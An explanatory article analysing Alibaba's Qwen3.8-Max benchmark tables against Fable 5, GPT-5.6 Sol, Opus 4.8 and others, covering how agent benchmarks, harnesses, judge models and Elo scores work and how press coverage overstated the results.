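# Qwen3.8-Max benchmark results against Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3

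## What did Alibaba release, and how are such models scored?

Qwen3.8-Max is a large language model made by Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. Like other models of its kind it reads and writes text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Alibaba began selling access on 3 August 2026 through its API, the interface by which other people's software sends requests to a model. The same day it published two tables of test scores, one for text, coding and agent work and one for images, video and the operation of a computer. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or files.)

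The tables compare Qwen3.8-Max with models from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most press coverage described the results as a near-tie at the top. For example, *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, described the scores as comparable to those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and occasionally better, but weaker on some tests of general reasoning.

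### From the preview to the open weights

Alibaba first showed the model on 19 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, under the name Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. Its Qwen team wrote on X that the model ranked "second only to Fable 5". According to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claims it's second only to Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company offered no scores to support this and no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. By contrast, Alibaba had published a full set of results with its previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, in May. Constantin (2026) made the same objection a day later in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model*, and reported that Alibaba's shares had still risen by as much as 5.4%.

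Nobody could check the claim because no test was named. The 3 August tables include numbers but no total or average across tests, so whether the model ranks second, third or lower depends on which rows a reader counts and how much weight each row gets.

When Alibaba (2026) launched the model in August, it promised to release the weights the following week. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model writes. A model has open weights when anyone may download and run them, subject to a licence. Qwen's news list on GitHub dates the release to 12 August (some reports give 13 August) and the release of a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to 14 August. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that Alibaba had not released the weights of any earlier Max model since the line began in January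 2025. TechNode reported that Alibaba followed on 2 September with Qwen3.8-Max-0902, a version trained further for coding and office work.

### Size, running cost and the two versions

Qwen3.8-Max is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which it uses 95 billion, about 4%, for each token. According to Qwen's model card, the open version has 92 layers, each with 512 small sub-networks called experts. In each layer, a routing step picks ten experts for each token, one shared expert always runs, and the rest stay idle.

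As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. For Qwen3.8-Max, that is about 190 billion operations, compared with 4.8 trillion if every parameter were active. The whole model still has to be in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 2.4 terabytes. Few teams can host a model that large themselves, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Most users will rent it from Alibaba or another provider.

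The Qwen model also uses less computation on long inputs. In standard attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others, doubling the length of a prompt quadruples the computation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026). Three in four of the Qwen model's layers instead use a variant called Gated DeltaNet, for which computation grows only in proportion to length. This matters for agents, which accumulate a long record of commands and outputs as they work.

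Alibaba's launch prices were $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 at its launch, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30. The price of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model writes, and some models write far more than others for the same task.

The version that people can download, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, lacks some of what Alibaba sells through the API:

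| | Qwen3.8-Max (API) | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (open weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | text, images, video | text only |
| Thinking before the answer | can be switched off | always on |
| Context | 1 million tokens by default | 262,144 tokens natively |
| Alibaba's built-in tools | yes | no |

Context is the amount of material a model can take into account at once. Qwen states that users can extend the open version's context to about 1.01 million tokens, so *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* slightly overstates the limitation when it reports that the open version lacks the million-token window. The licence lets most people use the weights freely. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must provide attribution, and firms that earn over $50 million a year by selling access to the model or coding assistants built on it need a separate agreement.

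The model card accompanies the open version, but its scores are listed under the name Qwen3.8-Max, with no separate column for the open version. The scores may therefore not all apply to the open weights.

### The four rivals

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with closed weights. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners, but adds safeguards for general use. These safeguards complicate any test of Fable 5, because a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when separate AI systems detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying Claude's abilities into another model. Anthropic calls this a fallback and said that more than 95% of sessions had none. It suspended access to Fable 5 after the launch and later restored it.

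GPT-5.6 Sol, which also has closed weights, is the largest of three models that OpenAI announced together. OpenAI gave a small group of partners access on 26 June 2026, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and released the model to the public on 9 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026).

Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed-weights model, is the oldest of the four, released on 19 February 2026, more than five months before Qwen3.8-Max. According to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, it ranked second of 162 models on the research group's composite index at release and has since dropped to joint 42nd of 248. Beating it in August 2026 therefore means less than beating Fable 5 or Sol.

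Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, is the only one of the four with open weights. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, three days before Alibaba's preview, and released the weights on 27 July. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, making it slightly larger than Alibaba's model. Nusca (2026), in *Is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max China's next top AI model?*, reported Alibaba's claim that its model edged out Kimi K3 on key benchmarks, but Kimi K3 has no column in either of Alibaba's tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears only in the table for images and video. The text and coding table has columns for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Max.

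### From a task to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In the simplest kind, the tester compares the model's answers with an answer key. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is one example. Agent benchmarks need a more complex setup, most importantly a harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and limits during a test.

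Terminal-Bench 2.1, the first row of Alibaba's table, shows the process. It tests work at the command line, the text window through which programmers control a computer. In an invented example, a task supplies a folder of server logs and requires a file listing the number of failed logins per user. The tester starts a sandbox, an isolated computer containing the logs. The harness, which for Qwen3.8-Max was Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, sends the model the instruction and a description of the tools it may use. The model generates its reasoning, then a command to list the files. Claude Code runs the command and returns the output. The model writes a script, runs it, gets an error, corrects the script and runs it again, continuing until it reports that the task is done or the five-hour time limit expires.

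After the model finishes, a checking program compares the final state of the sandbox with a target state, as Benchmark Explorer describes for Terminal-Bench 2. In this example, it checks whether the file exists and its counts are right. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, regardless of how well the script is written.

The tester then resets the sandbox and has the model start again from nothing. Repetition is necessary because a model picks each token partly at random, and may solve on Tuesday what it failed on Monday. Alibaba ran every Terminal-Bench task ten times and reported the average, which it writes as avg@10. In general, with N tasks and k attempts at each,

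score = 100 × (number of passes) ÷ (N × k).

If the model counts the logins correctly in eight attempts out of ten, that task contributes 0.8 to the sum over tasks. Qwen3.8-Max scored 86.6 over the whole set. This score doesn't measure reliability, because a model could reach it by solving about 87% of the tasks every time and the others never, or by solving each task about 87% of the time. The difference matters to an office that wants to leave an agent unattended overnight.

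Small gaps between models deserve little weight. On SkillsBench, another benchmark in the table, Fable 5 scored 70.9 and Qwen3.8-Max 70.2. Alibaba ran each of the 87 tasks three times, for 261 runs per model, so if each run simply passes or fails, the difference is fewer than two runs. More attempts would reduce the effect of luck in individual runs, but not the effect of which 87 tasks the benchmark's designers chose.

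Scores also depend on the harness and on reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model may think before it answers. Alibaba's table uses GPT-5.6 Sol's scores at "max", a top level that OpenAI introduced with that model. Qwen's open version defaults to "xhigh", the highest of its three levels. On Terminal-Bench, the rivals' scores came from harnesses other than Claude Code, so differences within a single row may not be due to the models alone.

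Because of fallbacks, a score reported for Fable 5 may include answers from Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, explains that when the API refuses a flagged request, testers can either mark the task as failed or enable a retry on Opus 4.8. Some testers wanted to measure Fable 5 alone, while others wanted to measure the service a customer would get. Alibaba notes only that its Fable 5 results "may involve fallbacks", without saying how many or in which rows.

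A lot of work, such as a legal memo or the look of a web page, has no target state that a program can check. Benchmarks for such work use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. For PaperBench, in which a model writes code to reproduce published AI research, Alibaba used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and averaged three runs of up to 12 hours each. A judge model can make mistakes or be biased toward a certain style, and a different judge might well have produced different scores.

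Some judges compare two outputs instead of grading one. On QwenReactBench, a test of building web projects, software displays the finished pages and a judge model that can see images assesses them. The results become Elo scores, a kind of rating that chess players also use. On the customary scale, the chance that the judge prefers model A to model B is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is A's rating minus B's. Fable 5 has 1770 on this test and Qwen3.8-Max 1724. The gap of 46 points looks large beside the differences in the percentage rows, but it means that Fable 5's page would win about 57% of the time.

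### Who did the measuring

Alibaba chose the tests in its tables and ran its own model on them. For the rivals, it ran some tests itself and copied other scores from public leaderboards and the rivals' own announcements. Model makers generally publish results this way. It lets them choose which tests and settings to report, though it does not make the numbers false. Five of the 31 rows in the text and coding table are benchmarks that Alibaba built and ran itself: QwenSWEBench, QwenQoderBench, QwenReactBench, QwenSVGBench and CoWorkBench.

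Outside testers have no model of their own to sell. The best known in this case is Artificial Analysis, which runs many companies' models through a common set of tests and combines the results of nine of them into its Intelligence Index. Such scores are better suited to ranking models, provided they come from the same edition of the test, so a score is of little use without its date and version. For example, SiliconANGLE reported in July that Qwen3.7-Max scored 56.6 on the index, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported 47 a few weeks later. Most likely, the index had changed in between or the two figures came from different settings.

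Arena is a public website where visitors type their own requests, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into Elo scores. Because there are no fixed tasks, nobody can prepare for the exact questions, and the questions are ones that people wanted to ask. But visitors who vote after a minute's reading may reward a clear layout or a confident tone, and will seldom catch a subtle error in a long answer. Alibaba put its Arena results in the first paragraph of its announcement, with fifth place for text and second for images.

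## How did it score on text and coding against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol?

By Alibaba's own figures, Qwen3.8-Max is behind Fable 5 and about level with GPT-5.6 Sol on text and coding, although the comparison varies a lot by kind of work. Alibaba's table has 31 rows, and Fable 5 has a score in 26 of them. Qwen3.8-Max wins seven of those, ties two and loses 17. Sol has a score in 28 rows, of which Qwen3.8-Max wins 13, ties one and loses 14.

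The scores below are from the model card that Qwen published with the open weights on 12 August 2026. They match the launch-day scores in *Qwen3.8-Max* (2026), an article from the technology company noze, where the two sources overlap. The last two columns show Anthropic's weaker model and Alibaba's previous flagship.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Max | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
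| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 74.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.7 | 80.0 | 64.6 | 69.2 | 60.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 56.6 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 | 21.6 |
| AndroidBench | 75.1 | 84.5 | 74.0 | 69.8 | 56.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 92.6 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 43.6 | 53.3 | 47.2 | 45.7 | 41.4 |
| IFBench | 82.8 | 63.5 | 72.7 | 62.2 | 79.1 |
| HealthBench | 60.2 | none | 55.3 | 52.4 | 54.5 |
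| PLawBench | 73.2 | 70.2 | 72.3 | 69.6 | 58.9 |
| PRBench-Legal | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 52.7 | 48.5 |
| PRBench-Finance | 58.3 | 55.8 | 55.5 | 51.9 | 46.8 |
| MRCR v2 (256K) | 92.9 | none | 93.8 | 83.2 | 86.7 |
| LongBench v2 | 66.3 | none | 67.1 | 69.1 | 65.3 |

### Coding

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the only one of these four coding tests on which Qwen3.8-Max beat Fable 5. People wrote and checked its 89 command-line tasks by hand. The tasks include compiling code, training models and configuring systems, in fields from scientific computing to security (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 in May to repair 28 of them. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, outside software had changed, some time and memory limits were too tight for valid solutions, and some instructions did not match the tests.

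Qwen3.8-Max leads Fable 5 by two points, or fewer than two tasks out of 89. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Fable 5 scores 83.8% ± 2.3 points in Claude Code and 80.5% in another harness, Terminus 2, so the lead is smaller than the uncertainty in a single score. Fable 5 also has the same score as Opus 4.8 in Alibaba's table, which is odd for a model that beats Opus 4.8 almost everywhere else. This may be partly because some tasks concern security, and Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 for certain security requests. Sol's lead over Qwen3.8-Max is similarly small, at 2.2 points.

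The gaps are much wider on SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, which both test work on large, existing software projects. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) contains 1,865 problems from 41 actively maintained code repositories. The model gets a repository and a description of a fault or missing feature, and must change the code so that it passes a set of tests. Many problems need changes in several files and could take a professional engineer hours or days. When Deng and Da published the benchmark in September 2025, the coding models they tested solved fewer than 45% of the problems on the first attempt.

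Qwen3.8-Max solves 67.7% of the problems, 12.3 points behind Fable 5 at 80.0% and 3.1 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6%.

Sol leads by 16.4 points on DeepSWE, a benchmark that the data company Datacurve built from 113 tasks across 91 open-source repositories in five programming languages. Epoch AI explains that Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public projects, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The agent works without internet access. A hand-written program then checks how the finished software behaves and accepts any correct solution, however its code is arranged.

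Qwen3.8-Max scores 11.1 points lower on DeepSWE, which uses fresh tasks, than on SWE-bench Pro. This drop alone is little evidence that it had seen SWE-bench Pro's answers, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 drop by similar amounts (10.0 and 10.2 points), although Sol gains 8.4. Its predecessor, Qwen3.7-Max, dropped much further, from 60.6% to 21.6%. Memorised answers could explain that drop, but so could a weakness on very long tasks.

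On AndroidBench, which tests Android app programming, Fable 5 finished well ahead, followed by Qwen3.8-Max and then Sol, the same order as on SWE-bench Pro. Alibaba ran each of the 95 public tasks three times, so the 1.1-point gap between Qwen3.8-Max and Sol amounts to about three of the 285 runs, and the 9.4-point gap between Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-Max amounts to about 27.

Fable 5's biggest lead in the table is also in software engineering, at 15.3 points on FrontierSWE, a test of very long projects. As noze pointed out on launch day, Qwen3.8-Max falls furthest behind Fable 5 on work in real code repositories. Opus 4.8 also beats Qwen3.8-Max on SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, but each wins six of the 12 coding rows, so on these figures Opus 4.8 is a closer match for Qwen3.8-Max in coding than Fable 5 is.

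### Scientific and expert knowledge

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists to be hard to answer with a web search. Qwen3.8-Max and Fable 5 both scored 92.6%, and Sol scored 94.1%, a difference of three questions. All five models in the table scored between 92.0% and 94.1%, so the test can no longer separate them, and the tie is weak evidence that Qwen3.8-Max knows as much science as Fable 5.

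Humanity's Last Exam is still hard for all four models, and Qwen3.8-Max scores lowest. The exam contains about 2,500 questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, many of them on obscure points that only a few specialists would know. Fable 5 answers 53.3% correctly, Sol 47.2%, Opus 4.8 45.7% and Qwen3.8-Max 43.6%. With that many questions, the 9.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-Max is far too large to be luck.

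The table has a second row for the same exam with tools, such as web search, that let a model look things up or calculate. With them, Qwen3.8-Max rises to 56.2%, Sol to 58.0% and Fable 5 to 64.5%. All three gain between 10 and 13 points, Qwen3.8-Max the most. Its gap to Sol halves, from 3.6 points to 1.8, as one would expect if it had trailed partly because it lacked knowledge it could look up. Its gap to Fable 5 shrinks only to 8.3 points, so looking things up does not close most of that gap.

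### Following instructions

Qwen3.8-Max's largest win in the table is on IFBench, where it beats Fable 5 by 19.3 points and Sol by 10.1. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) presents the test, which has 300 prompts. Each prompt combines a request that a user might make of a chatbot with one or two conditions on the form of the answer, such as writing two statements for every question. The conditions come from a list of 58 kinds. A short program checks whether the answer meets them, so the score doesn't depend on a judge model or on taste, but it also doesn't measure the answer's quality in other respects.

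The skill is useful, for example to a business whose software breaks if a reply comes back in the wrong format, but developers can train for it directly. Pyatkin and colleagues did so with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes answers like those that pass the check more likely. Their practice conditions differed from those in the test. A model with 8 billion parameters rose from 28.9% to 45.9%, and an older Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters reached about 54%. At the time, much larger models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

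The training lowered one model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues also found that trained models tended to put the condition ahead of the task. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that repeated no words, for example, they would follow the word rule even if it made the recipe worse. A high IFBench score can therefore come from narrow training, and a lead on it doesn't show that a model is more capable in general. Alibaba has not said whether it trained Qwen3.8-Max this way.

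Most of the advantage also predates Qwen3.8-Max. In May, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* reported 79.1% on IFBench for Qwen3.7-Max, 15.6 points above Fable 5's score in the August table. The same page listed DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 77.0%. So at least two Chinese developers already had models well above the American ones on this test. The lead seems more likely to come from differences in what the companies train for than from any breakthrough in the new model.

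### Law, finance, health and long documents

Four of the rows each test professional questions in a single field. HealthBench scores replies in health conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. PLawBench sets tasks from legal practice. PRBench has separate sets of hard questions for lawyers and finance professionals, also scored against criteria from experts. A judge model usually does the scoring on all of these, and for PLawBench Alibaba used a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

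Qwen3.8-Max has the highest score in the table on HealthBench, PLawBench and PRBench-Finance, and ties with Fable 5 and Sol for first place on PRBench-Legal at 57.6. Its leads are small. It beats Fable 5 by 3.0 points on PLawBench and 2.5 on PRBench-Finance, and beats Sol by 0.9 to 4.9 points on the three benchmarks it leads outright. HealthBench is its best result of the four, but the table has no Fable 5 score there, so the comparison is only with Sol and Opus 4.8.

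On $OneMillion-Bench, however, a harder set of professional tasks spanning several fields, Qwen3.8-Max scored 52.5, below Sol's 53.8 and Fable 5's 55.9. The professional benchmarks place it among the best models for this kind of question, but the scores are too close and too dependent on the judge to show that it leads.

The table has no Fable 5 scores for long inputs. In MRCR v2, a long conversation contains eight very similar requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third of eight poems about the same animal. At 256,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-Max scored 92.9, Sol 93.8 and Opus 4.8 83.2. LongBench v2 consists of multiple-choice questions about long documents, which require more reasoning and less exact recall. Opus 4.8 scored highest with 69.1, followed by Sol with 67.1 and Qwen3.8-Max with 66.3.

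Qwen3.8-Max finds a passage in a long text about as reliably as Sol but is slightly worse at drawing conclusions from the text. The MRCR score covers only about a quarter of the million-token context that Alibaba advertises. Models often get worse as the input grows, so the score may not hold at a million tokens.

### Counting all 31 rows

Alibaba sorts its rows into three groups. Coding agent has 12 rows, general agent, which is mostly office work and tool use, has nine, and general capabilities has ten. The results for Qwen3.8-Max, in the order won, tied and lost, are:

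| Group | Against Fable 5 | Against GPT-5.6 Sol | Against Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 3–0–8 | 6–0–4 | 6–0–6 |
| General agent | 1–0–7 | 3–0–5 | 6–1–2 |
| General capabilities | 3–2–2 | 4–1–5 | 8–0–2 |
| All rows | 7–2–17 | 13–1–14 | 20–1–10 |

(One benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, has two scores in a single row. The count uses the first, the share of tasks passed.)

Qwen3.8-Max beat Fable 5 on seven benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.1, PaperBench, QwenSVGBench, WideSearch, IFBench, PLawBench and PRBench-Finance. It led by two points or less on two of them, Terminal-Bench and WideSearch.

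If the two models were equally good and the rows were independent, Qwen3.8-Max would win seven or fewer of the 24 untied rows about 3% of the time. The true figure is higher because the rows are not independent, since a model that is good at one coding test tends to be good at the next. On the other hand, Alibaba chose the tests, and a company has little reason to choose ones that make its own model look bad.

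Fable 5's advantage is clearer from the size of the gaps. Two rows use Elo scores, which can't be compared with the rest. Fable 5 leads by more than five points in nine of the other 24, while Qwen3.8-Max does so only on IFBench. Fable 5's average lead is 3.1 points, or 4.0 without IFBench, though an average across such different tests is crude.

Qwen3.8-Max and Sol are nearly even on average, with Qwen3.8-Max ahead by about 0.2 points. Qwen3.8-Max leads by more than five points in three rows, and Sol does in two. Sol is much better on DeepSWE, for instance, while Qwen3.8-Max is much better on JobBench, a test of office work.

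The count against Sol also depends on Alibaba's five in-house benchmarks, since Qwen3.8-Max beats Sol on four of them. Without those five, its record against Sol changes from 13–1–14 to 9–1–13. Its record against Fable 5 changes from 7–2–17 to 6–2–13, so it still loses more than twice as often as it wins. Fable 5 wins four of the five in-house tests, which is some reassurance that Alibaba did not simply build them to favor Qwen.

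Fable 5 has no score in five rows, which probably makes the comparison slightly more favorable to Qwen3.8-Max. Fable 5 equals or beats Opus 4.8 in all 26 rows where it has a score, and Opus 4.8 beats Qwen3.8-Max in two of the five rows without a Fable 5 score. Those two are LongBench v2 and NL2Repo-Bench, in which a model writes a whole code repository from a description. Opus 4.8 leads by 13.5 points on NL2Repo-Bench. Fable 5 would most likely have beaten Qwen3.8-Max on both.

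### The gain over Qwen3.7-Max

Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max on 20 May 2026, about eleven weeks before Qwen3.8-Max. The newer model is ahead in all 31 rows. The largest gain is on DeepSWE, from 21.6 to 56.6, followed by FrontierSWE (40.7 to 73.5) and PaperBench (64.8 to 93.0). The AndroidBench score rose from 56.5 to 75.1, and the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 74.5 to 86.6.

noze observed that the largest jumps came where the old model was weakest. That is true of DeepSWE and JobBench, but Humanity's Last Exam doesn't fit. Qwen3.7-Max was weak there too, with 41.4, and the new model gained only 2.2 points. The kind of task explains more than the starting score does. In the ten coding rows that do not use Elo, the average gain is 19 points. In the ten rows for general capabilities, where a model mostly answers questions, it is about 6. GPQA Diamond moved by 0.2, less than half a question.

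This pattern fits Alibaba's explanation for the improvement in practical work, which it credits to more reinforcement learning, in more simulated environments and with more computing power. This training teaches a model to finish a task, and to notice an error message and try again. It adds few facts, and Humanity's Last Exam mostly rewards facts and hard reasoning. Alibaba has not published an experiment that separates the effect of this training from other causes, such as the new model's size.

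The old model would have beaten Fable 5 and Sol in only one row of this table, IFBench. Qwen3.8-Max beats Fable 5 in seven rows and Sol in 13. This is a large change for a developer that was behind almost everywhere in May, and the evidence for it is better than for most comparisons in the table because Alibaba had full access to both the old model and the new one. In November, Alibaba said that its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, outscored Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1 in coding tests, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026).

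### Was it "comparable" to Fable 5?

Bloomberg's launch-day report, *Alibaba Releases Biggest AI Model With Performance Rivaling Anthropic* (2026), said Qwen3.8-Max had "comparable or sometimes better scores" than Fable 5. The Italian site Punto Informatico went further, claiming in its headline that the model surpasses both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 (*Qwen3.8-Max di Alibaba supera GPT-5.6 Sol e Fable 5*). Alibaba's own announcement was more careful and did not mention Fable 5.

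There is a fair case for calling the two models "comparable". They score within two points of each other in eight of the 24 rows that do not use Elo, including GPQA Diamond, PRBench-Legal and several tests of office work, such as CoWorkBench (74.8 against 75.9). These scores give little reason to prefer either model for help with contracts, financial questions, or routine work on documents and spreadsheets. Qwen3.8-Max costs far less per token.

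The word is inaccurate for programming, which is the main reason many customers buy such models, and for difficult expert questions. The gap of 12 or 13 points on SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE is larger than the one between Qwen3.8-Max and Opus 4.8. "Surpasses" is wrong for Fable 5 on any reading of the whole table.

Part of the explanation is which rows the reports picked. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn put the claim in its headline, *性能与Anthropic Fable 5相当！* ("Performance comparable to Anthropic's Fable 5!"). Its article reproduced Alibaba's table as an image, but the text discussed only six of the 31 rows: PaperBench, IFBench, HealthBench, CoWorkBench, JobBench and WideSearch. The text didn't discuss any of the nine rows that Fable 5 wins by more than five points. It also listed HealthBench as a benchmark where Qwen3.8-Max matched or beat Fable 5, although Fable 5 has no score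 there.

Qwen3.8-Max won some coding rows, but it lost eight of the 11 it shares with Fable 5, compared with only two of seven in general capabilities. Other reports reversed this pattern. *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* named general reasoning as the weak spot and reported that the model beat leading American systems on several coding and engineering tests. The article also said Alibaba had not yet published a full benchmark table, although noze had quoted from one a day earlier, so the outlet's staff may never have seen the rows that contradict their summary.

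Alibaba's July slogan, "second only to Fable 5", is more accurate than the headlines. Fable 5 does rank first in the table, but the text scores do not put Qwen3.8-Max ahead of Sol, against which it has 13 wins and 14 losses.

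## What do the long-horizon agent results show?

Alibaba promotes Qwen3.8-Max mainly for long-horizon tasks, which take an agent hundreds of steps or keep it running for hours or days. Alibaba's evidence comes from benchmarks, where several models attempt the same tasks, and from demonstrations, where Alibaba gave its own model one large job and reported the outcome.

The scores below come from Qwen's model card, except the RecreationBench ones, which come from Qwen's launch post of 3 August. Qwen3.8-Max beats Fable 5 on two of the ten benchmarks where both have scores, and GPT-5.6 Sol on five of nine.

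| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Max | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (Code-Dev) | 93.0 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 80.3 | 64.8 |
| FrontierSWE | 73.5 | 88.8 | none | 70.0 | 40.7 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 55.9 | none | none | 69.4 | 47.2 |
| MLS-Bench-Lite | 41.0 | 49.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| CoWorkBench | 74.8 | 75.9 | 71.5 | 72.3 | 64.6 |
| WorkSpaceBench | 67.7 | 68.7 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 61.4 |
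| JobBench | 53.4 | 57.4 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 31.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam, tasks passed | 27.0 | none | 30.6 | 27.0 | 11.8 |
| Agents' Last Exam, partial credit | 52.4 | none | 53.6 | 45.1 | 31.1 |
| Automation-Bench | 27.3 | 29.1 | 29.7 | 27.2 | 14.2 |
| Toolathlon Verified | 72.5 | 77.9 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| WideSearch | 81.9 | 81.2 | none | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| RecreationBench | 51.7 | 56.1 | 47.6 | 48.0 | 30.2 (Qwen3.7-Plus) |

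### Reproducing research papers

Qwen3.8-Max has the highest PaperBench score in the table, but Alibaba ran a reduced version of the test. In the full version, described in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents must repeat the experiments from 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference without seeing the original code. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to break the work down into 8,316 requirements, each of which an attempt either meets or fails. Some requirements concern whether the code contains a correct version of the method, others whether the experiments ran, and the hardest whether the results match the paper's. To check the results, the tester copies the agent's files to a fresh computer and runs them.

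Alibaba used Code-Dev mode, which skips that run and keeps only the requirements about the code. A judge model reads the program and grades whether each part appears correct. A program could therefore score well even if it crashes on starting or its results contradict the paper. Starace and colleagues described the mode as less robust and found only a weak correlation (0.48) between its scores and those on the full test for OpenAI's o1.

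The mode also prevents a direct comparison with human scores. Researchers with machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts. But they took the full test, so Qwen3.8-Max's 93.0 doesn't mean it did twice as well.

The judge is another source of error. The best one in the original study scored 0.83 for agreement with human graders, where 1 is perfect. Alibaba's judge, Claude Opus 4.6, is much newer and probably better, but a different judge could still reverse the 2.5-point lead over Sol. The 28-point gain over Qwen3.7-Max is far too large to be explained by the choice of judge.

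### Building software over many hours

FrontierSWE has some of the longest tasks of any coding benchmark. The current version has 34 tasks and allows up to 20 hours for each, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. One task is to rewrite git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, in a different programming language, and another is to train a model to forecast the weather. This version came out in September, so Alibaba's August scores come from an earlier one.

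Qwen3.8-Max's score of 73.5 is a "dominance score", which Alibaba recalculated from the raw results, not the percentage of the work that the model completed. The name suggests a measure of how often one model outdoes the others. Version 2 of FrontierSWE scores each task from 0 to 100%, and on 1 September the leader, Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1, averaged 57%, according to AnotherWrapper's *FrontierSWE v2* (2026). Fable 5's 15.3-point lead in Alibaba's table is good evidence that it is better at such projects, but it doesn't show how much of a project either model finishes.

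In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), an agent gets one requirements document and an empty folder, and must build a complete, installable software package. Alibaba disabled commands that would have let the agent download the original project and submit it.

*From Repositories to Training Environments*, a November 2026 paper on coding agents, fills one of the gaps in Alibaba's row by listing Sol at 56.8, almost level with Qwen3.8-Max at 55.9. It lists Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Alibaba left out of its text table, at 33.4. Gemini is also behind on two other coding tests in the paper, by 13.5 points on SWE-bench Pro and 16.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The paper's scores for Qwen3.8-Max are identical to Alibaba's, so its figures probably come from published results, and the test conditions may differ between models.

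On MLS-Bench-Lite, Alibaba gave Qwen3.8-Max five hours per task, and it scored lower than Fable 5, Sol and Opus 4.8. PaperBench is the only one of these four long coding tests on which it beat Fable 5 or Sol, and a program that didn't work could have earned the same score.

### Office work, tools and web research

The scores are closer on the office benchmarks. On CoWorkBench, Alibaba's own set of long tasks in computer science, finance, law, medicine and other fields, Qwen3.8-Max finished 1.1 points behind Fable 5. It finished 1.0 points behind Fable 5 on WorkSpaceBench and beat Sol on both. The gaps were wider on JobBench, where it was 4.0 points behind Fable 5 and 8.0 ahead of Sol. It also ranked just behind Fable 5 on GDPval-AA, an outside ranking of professional work, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported.

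On the two hardest tests, every model fails most of the time. Alibaba used the 600 public tasks of Automation-Bench, and Qwen3.8-Max completed about 164 of them (27.3%) on the first attempt. Fable 5 completed about 175 and Sol about 178.

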